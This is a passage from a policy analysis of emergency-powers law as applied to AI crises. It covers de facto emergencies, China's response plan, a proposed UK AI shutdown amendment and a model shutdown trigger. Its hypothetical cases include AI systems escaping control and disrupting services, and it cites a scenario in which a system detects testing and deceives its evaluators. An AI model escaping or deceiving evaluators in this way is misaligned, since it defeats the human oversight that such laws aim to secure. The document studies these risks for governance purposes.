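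Hungary fits the statistical findings about powers better. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* gives its 2011 constitution an overall score of 0.71, compared with an average of 0.31 for democracies. The score predates the migration crisis, so the later emergencies cannot have caused it. But one country's experience cannot show that the extra powers caused those emergencies.

### Emergencies that nobody declares

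Narrow triggers carry a risk too, because a government that cannot declare an emergency may take exceptional measures anyway and create a de facto emergency. The International Law Association describes de facto emergencies in which a government keeps using emergency powers after the emergency expires, writes them into ordinary law or refuses to declare an emergency at all, as Russia did in Chechnya.

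Nigeria is an example of the first. In 2013 it declared an emergency in three northern states over the insurgency by Boko Haram, an Islamist armed group. Parliament did not renew the emergency in late 2014, but a US State Department report quoted by the association found that the lapse had "little to no effect on day-to-day operations" there.

De facto emergencies are harder to monitor because the government does not announce a start date, ask parliament for approval or notify a treaty body. The association found no mention of an emergency in most of the UN human-rights review documents it examined, although outside sources revealed several. It argues, however, that courts should judge undeclared emergency measures at least as strictly as measures taken under a notified derogation, because a state that has not derogated has not claimed any extra leeway.

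None of these examples shows that narrow wording was the cause. Nigeria's government had already declared an emergency, and Russia probably wanted to avoid admitting that it was fighting an armed conflict. The best statistical evidence is indirect, because it compares leaders' decree powers rather than the triggers for an emergency. *This time is different?* found that 79 per cent of democracies whose leaders had weak decree powers declared an emergency over the pandemic. Where leaders had strong decree powers, the share was 41 per cent if an emergency would bring them few extra powers and 60 per cent if it would bring many. Governments that could already act by decree apparently had less need to declare an emergency, but the pattern did not hold for all autocracies.

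India's response to COVID-19 may be the closest example. The government imposed a strict national lockdown by executive decree, without declaring an emergency or involving parliament. Bjørnskov and Voigt suggest that it avoided a declaration because earlier abuses had made emergencies unpopular. Another possible reason is that the constitution requires a war, external aggression or an armed rebellion, and a pandemic is none of these. If that was the reason, the 1978 amendment prevented a formal emergency in 2020 but not the lockdown, and the stricter rules on parliamentary approval never applied.

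### Should emergency powers go beyond security?

In *Emergency Powers for Good*, Berkeley law professors Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos argue that the law should openly accept some uses of emergency powers outside national security. They defend a limited set of "transformative" measures, which permanently change the pre-crisis status quo. They point out that many modern emergencies concern the economy, public health or energy, and that governments already use such crises to pursue wider policies.

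The proposal does not depend on a narrow trigger. It still requires a severe crisis, a clear procedure and a time limit. But a court would ask whether a transformative measure has broad support across party lines and whether it unfairly burdens vulnerable groups, instead of asking whether it is proportionate.

Kevin Schmidt and Thomas Kimbrell work for the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which campaigns to limit presidential emergency powers. In *Unlawful Actions for Good*, they object that fear produces consensus during a crisis and discourages critics from speaking. A permanent measure would outlast that consensus. They add that legislation is already the constitutional way to show consensus, and that the proposal does not specify how much consensus is enough.

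Chachko and Linos illustrate this with the 2008 rescue of American carmakers, which they consider a legitimate use of emergency powers. President Bush used money that Congress had approved for financial institutions, after the Senate voted down a separate bill to help the carmakers.

Chachko and Linos, in *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, reply that their test is stricter than the critics suggest. Consensus alone is never enough, because a measure must also pass the test on vulnerable groups. Two of their three American examples, President Trump's border wall and President Biden's student-loan forgiveness, fail. They also intend their test only for stable democracies with strong courts.

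The reply answers the charge that they would let presidents do as they like, but not the objection about measuring consensus. Chachko and Linos say the leaders of both parties supported the rescue, while Schmidt and Kimbrell say Bush acted against the objections of his own party's leaders. If scholars cannot agree on this years later, a judge would find it very hard to measure consensus during a crisis. The time limit is also a weak answer to the complaint about permanence, since the purpose of a transformative measure is to have lasting effects.

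The distinction between temporary and transformative measures is still useful for AI. A two-week halt to one dangerous model is an ordinary emergency measure, and a court can review whether it is proportionate. A permanent ban on training advanced models would change the whole industry, and broad support in a frightened parliament would be a poor reason to impose it by decree.

### What this means for AI claims

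None of these studies includes an emergency over an AI system, so any conclusion about AI is an inference from other crises.

| Measured result | Possible implication for AI |
|---|---|
| Easier rules go with more emergencies over natural disasters | Governments might declare more readily over a sudden network failure, as in Case B2 |
| Easier rules do not go with more emergencies over political turmoil | Looser wording might make little difference to emergencies over riots caused by AI |
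| Political emergencies are more likely during an economic crisis | Mass job losses might raise the risk of a declaration, whatever the trigger |
| The powers on offer predicted pandemic declarations | A declaration that unlocks many powers might be tempting even if AI is only a pretext |

The first inference is fairly weak, because the study's "easier rules" included rules on who declares an emergency and who approves it. The last inference is probably the safest, since the pandemic was a new kind of crisis for many governments, as an AI crisis would be. This inference also supports part of Frazier's warning about the routine use of emergency powers over AI, particularly in the United States, where one declaration makes many powers available.

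Case C, in which a company reports a dangerous capability before any harm, has no close parallel in the data. Vague wording could matter more here than it did in past crises because outsiders can hardly check a claim about an unreleased model. South Korea's Constitutional Court was able to reject a claim based on suspicion because its test required an actual crisis. A court applying a clause about "general danger" would have less basis for rejecting such a claim. This is a good reason to be wary of vague triggers for AI, but nobody has tested whether vague wording has this effect.

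A narrow trigger might also have less effect in Case C than its supporters hope. The government might need only one company's cooperation, which it could get privately by threatening to cancel contracts or promising favourable treatment. The company might then withhold the model or give officials access to it without any declaration, vote in parliament or notice to a treaty body. If the company kept the arrangement secret, perhaps no one else would know enough to challenge it.

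## Should emergency laws name AI?

A legislature that wants its laws to cover an AI crisis could name AI as a ground for declaring an emergency, or define an emergency by the harm done, whatever the cause. It could instead pass an ordinary law that gives officials a narrow power over AI systems, so that they can act without a general state of emergency. China's emergency plan already names AI, and members of the British Parliament have proposed a power to switch AI systems off.

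### China's emergency plan

In February 2025 the Communist Party's leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a new National Emergency Response Plan. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report that the plan lists "artificial intelligence security" among the areas for "mass monitoring and prevention", alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. They conclude that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. One entry in a list is weak evidence, but two months later President Xi Jinping also called for "early risk warning and emergency response" systems for AI.

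The plan is an official policy document, not a statute. Ministries and local governments must follow it when they prepare for emergencies, but their powers over companies and citizens come from legislation, mainly the Emergency Response Law. That law covers sudden events, including accidents, that cause or may cause serious harm to society. It would probably apply to B2, in which a runaway AI system disrupts communications nationwide, even if the plan did not mention AI.

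A constitutional state of emergency is a separate and much rarer step. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, decides whether to impose one on the whole country or a whole province, and the State Council decides for part of a province. China did not declare one even when it locked down Wuhan in January 2020. The plan names AI as something for officials to watch for, but this does not make an AI incident a ground for a state of emergency.

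A Chinese standards committee has since issued guidelines that sort security incidents at generative AI services into ten categories and four levels of severity. But Zhang and colleagues find that China's AI rules still deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that the country's preparations for catastrophe remain underdeveloped.

### Adding AI to the list of grounds

If North Macedonia added "major AI incidents" to the natural disasters and epidemics in Article 125 of its constitution, its government could declare an emergency in B2 without having to classify a computer program as an epidemic. Officials would also save time they might otherwise spend debating whether a software failure counts as an accident.

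However, an emergency ground that names AI might exclude very little. A list of causes restrains a government because invasions and earthquakes are rare and easy to recognise. But hospitals, banks and telephone networks use AI every day, so after almost any serious failure an official could find an AI system that had played some part. Defining AI would not necessarily help. Members of the British Parliament have proposed a definition that covers any machine-based system that can infer from its input how to produce "predictions, digital content, recommendations, decisions or other similar outputs", which would include an email spam filter.

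The word "major" would keep out trivial incidents, but then the severity of the harm would matter more than whether AI was involved. Naming AI could also exclude crises that deserve the same treatment. In Case A1, AI agents cut off payments and power for nine days. If human hackers had caused the same outage, people would have suffered just as much, but the new ground would not have applied. The government might also spend the first days of the crisis trying to prove that AI was responsible.

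### Defining the harm and ignoring the cause

A definition based on harm avoids these problems. The British Civil Contingencies Act does not mention AI, yet it covers both A1 and B2 because they disrupt essential services. Parliament can also limit such a definition with a closed list of harms, as it did in that Act, so ignoring the cause need not make the wording vague. (The evidence on whether vague wording leads to more emergency claims is weak anyway.)

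This approach works much less well before any harm has occurred. In B1, an AI system has escaped but hurt no one, and in Case C, a company has only reported a dangerous capability. In both cases, the government would have to rely on a prediction, and a court could not tell from a list of harms how reliable that prediction must be.

An emergency declaration may also give ministers far more power than they need. Under the British Act, they could make broad regulations even if they only wanted one company to turn off some computers.

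### A narrow power to switch systems off

The third option is to give officials a specific shutdown power before a crisis begins. Existing laws already allow some shutdowns, but they leave gaps when an AI system moves quickly between machines or when no human has committed a crime.

#### The British amendment

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed adding a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The campaign group ControlAI worked on the proposal with him and says more than ten MPs from several parties support it (ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*). The House of Commons debated it with many other amendments on 16 June 2026 (Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026) but did not add it to the bill. Lord Clement-Jones then proposed a similar clause in the House of Lords.

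The Lords version, printed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would let ministers make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or widely used AI systems. The trigger is an "AI security or operational emergency". The Secretary of State must have reasonable grounds to believe that:

- one or more "relevant network and information systems" have suffered "a security or operational compromise";
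- an AI system running in data centres or deployed on a substantial scale has caused or contributed to this, "whether through autonomous or non-autonomous means";
- the compromise "poses a catastrophic risk".

A risk is catastrophic if it has "a reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to" any of three harms: "large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services"; a "significant degradation" of the country's national security, defence or intelligence capabilities; or "severe, large-scale harm to human life".

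The clause answers some of Frazier's questions about who would use an AI kill switch and when. The regulations would also have to require companies to have shutdown equipment and secure communication channels, and to hold regular exercises. The Secretary of State would have to give Parliament a report with reasons within seven days of ordering a shutdown.

The wording has several weaknesses, though. Despite the name "last-resort powers", the trigger does not require other powers to be inadequate. It sets no limit on how far away the harm may be, and the Secretary of State needs no outside technical finding. In the Commons version, the right to apply to the High Court covers action by officials over a suspected breach of the preparation rules, but not a shutdown order by the Secretary of State. The Lords version has the same structure, but one of its cross-references seems to point to the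 wrong subsection. A company could still seek ordinary judicial review of a shutdown order, but the clause should probably give it a faster route.

The British government rejected a "kill switch" for dangerous AI in September 2026. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes a BBC report in which the Cabinet Office argued that blocking models in the UK "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that a British switch would offer little protection against superintelligence built in the United States.

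A national switch gives a government no authority over foreign servers, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone. But a general state of emergency doesn't give a government that authority either, and the objection is weaker when the dangerous copies are running on British machines.

In October the government proposed a different amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Smith (2026) objected in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Inspection is less drastic than a shutdown and could supply the evidence that a government lacks in Case C.

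The bill was still before Parliament on 24 November, when the Commons considered the Lords' changes, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). It is unclear whether those changes included the shutdown clause, but the government's opposition makes that unlikely.

#### American proposals

Recent American state laws focus on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". New York's RAISE Act has similar rules, with a 72-hour deadline. Neither law creates an emergency power to shut down a model. In an April 2026 column in The Progressive, a university student complained that officials who received such a report could do nothing about it, and called for legal authority to shut down a dangerous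 system as soon as a crisis begins.

California's legislature came closer in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down completely. The bill did not address a government's power to order a shutdown, and the governor vetoed it. Senator Sanders's bill would pause advanced AI whether or not there was an emergency.

#### Agreements drafted in advance

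A national law cannot reach copies of an AI system in another country, but an international treaty might. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that rivalry between the United States and China makes a binding global agreement close to impossible for now, but that a crisis could briefly change this. It proposes that governments draft "off-the-shelf" treaties, with agreed limits on unacceptable risks, that states could adopt quickly in a crisis.

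Their main evidence is historical. The Chernobyl disaster led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the 2007–08 financial crisis led to the Financial Stability Board. They find that reforms after a crisis work best when institutions and technical expertise already exist. At the national level, they recommend shutdown protocols, "pre-defined trigger conditions" for crisis decisions, and formal crisis roles for AI safety institutes.

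Preparing a text in advance would avoid hasty drafting. But an unsigned treaty binds nobody, so it would not help in the first hours of B1 or B2, when stopping the copies is easiest. States may also still disagree after a disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves note that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model files. It might be more useful for states to sign a small agreement now, requiring each to act quickly on requests to remove escaped systems, than to prepare an ambitious one for signing after a catastrophe.

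#### What a narrow law leaves out

The most serious objection to narrow powers is that lawmakers can provide only for problems they foresee. In a pilot exercise, Mengesha and colleagues found that some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 government capabilities they rated, with no substitutes, so lacking even one could make the whole response fail. Those ratings are tentative, but they suggest a shutdown power would be only part of what a government needed. In A1, for example, turning off the AI agents would not restart the payment system or deliver fuel to hospitals.

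Passing even a narrow law can also take years. The British bill has been in development for more than five years (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). A country therefore also needs a general emergency law, preferably one based on harm, for crises that its narrower laws do not cover. Of these measures, adding AI by name to the general law would help the least.

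### A model trigger

The following wording sets four conditions on a single power, the power to turn off AI systems. It therefore names AI, but it would not make AI a general ground for an emergency.

A minister may order the shutdown of an AI system, or of the computers running it, for up to seven days if:

1. the system is causing, or will probably cause, many deaths or the loss of an essential service across at least one region;
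2. this harm has begun or will probably begin within 14 days;
3. the minister shows in writing that no other legal power could prevent or limit the harm in time;
4. a technical body independent of the government and the developer has examined the evidence and confirmed the first two points.

Any time limit is somewhat arbitrary, but 14 days was chosen because a legislature can sometimes deal with a more distant danger itself. In March 2020, for example, the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in less than a week.

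| Case | Does the model trigger allow a shutdown? | Would the Lords amendment? |
|---|---|---|
| A1: AI agents cut off payments and power | Yes, if investigators can locate the agents and ordinary powers are too slow | Probably |
| B1: an AI system escapes but harms no one | No, because nothing shows that harm will begin within 14 days | Only if it has compromised an important network and the risk is catastrophic |
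| B2: an escaped system disrupts communications | Yes, if ordinary powers are too slow | Probably |
| C: a company reports a dangerous capability | No, because a capability alone does not show that harm is near | No, because no network has been compromised |

A1 can qualify even though the attacker is unknown, because the conditions concern the AI system and the harm. The system may still be hard to find, and the order would be useless if the agents were running abroad.

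The result in B1 is the least satisfactory because the trigger would make responders wait when they have the best chance of stopping an escaped system, before it spreads. Lowering the threshold for harm would help in B1 but make the power easier to misuse against other systems. A separate, ordinary rule might work better, requiring hosting companies to remove an escaped copy once a regulator has shown them that it escaped. Removal would cost them little, so the rule would not need to depend on an emergency.

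#### How the trigger could fail

The word "probably" excludes a catastrophe that has a 20 per cent chance of happening next week, although most people would want the government to prevent it. The law could accept a lower probability when the possible harm is greater, but a government could then meet the test more easily by imagining a worse disaster. A fixed minimum, such as a one in ten chance of mass deaths, would limit this a little, though experts would struggle to estimate the chance so precisely.

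The technical finding could also cause delay. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disagreement over whether a danger threshold has been crossed can block action, and that there is no reliable way to confirm that the thresholds AI developers publish have been crossed. The AI system might also make the evidence misleading. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a system can recognise when it is being tested, and its evaluators doubt they could tell if it was deceiving them. The paper recommends placing auditors inside AI companies, much like resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Such auditors could at least start their assessment with records they already knew.

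For the most urgent cases, the law could allow a 48-hour shutdown before the technical body reports. It would have to forbid a second such order on the same facts, or a minister could avoid the independent check by issuing one every two days.

Independence is hard to guarantee too. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government, so it would not meet the fourth condition. Giving such an institute a formal role in managing crises, as Chatham House recommends, could worsen the problem, because the institute might then have to judge whether its own powers were needed.

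A government could also satisfy the third condition through neglect. If it never asked parliament for ordinary powers over escaped AI systems, it could truthfully say it had none. Costa Rica's Constitutional Chamber refuses to treat a problem as an emergency when officials' own mismanagement made it urgent, and judges could apply the same rule to an AI crisis. But applying it strictly would leave people unprotected because an earlier government had failed to prepare.

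A data centre that runs an AI system may also serve newspapers, opposition groups and hospitals. A government facing mass protests could claim that a dangerous model was running there and shut down the whole building. The independent finding would make this harder, but the law should also require officials to turn off no more than they must to stop the model.
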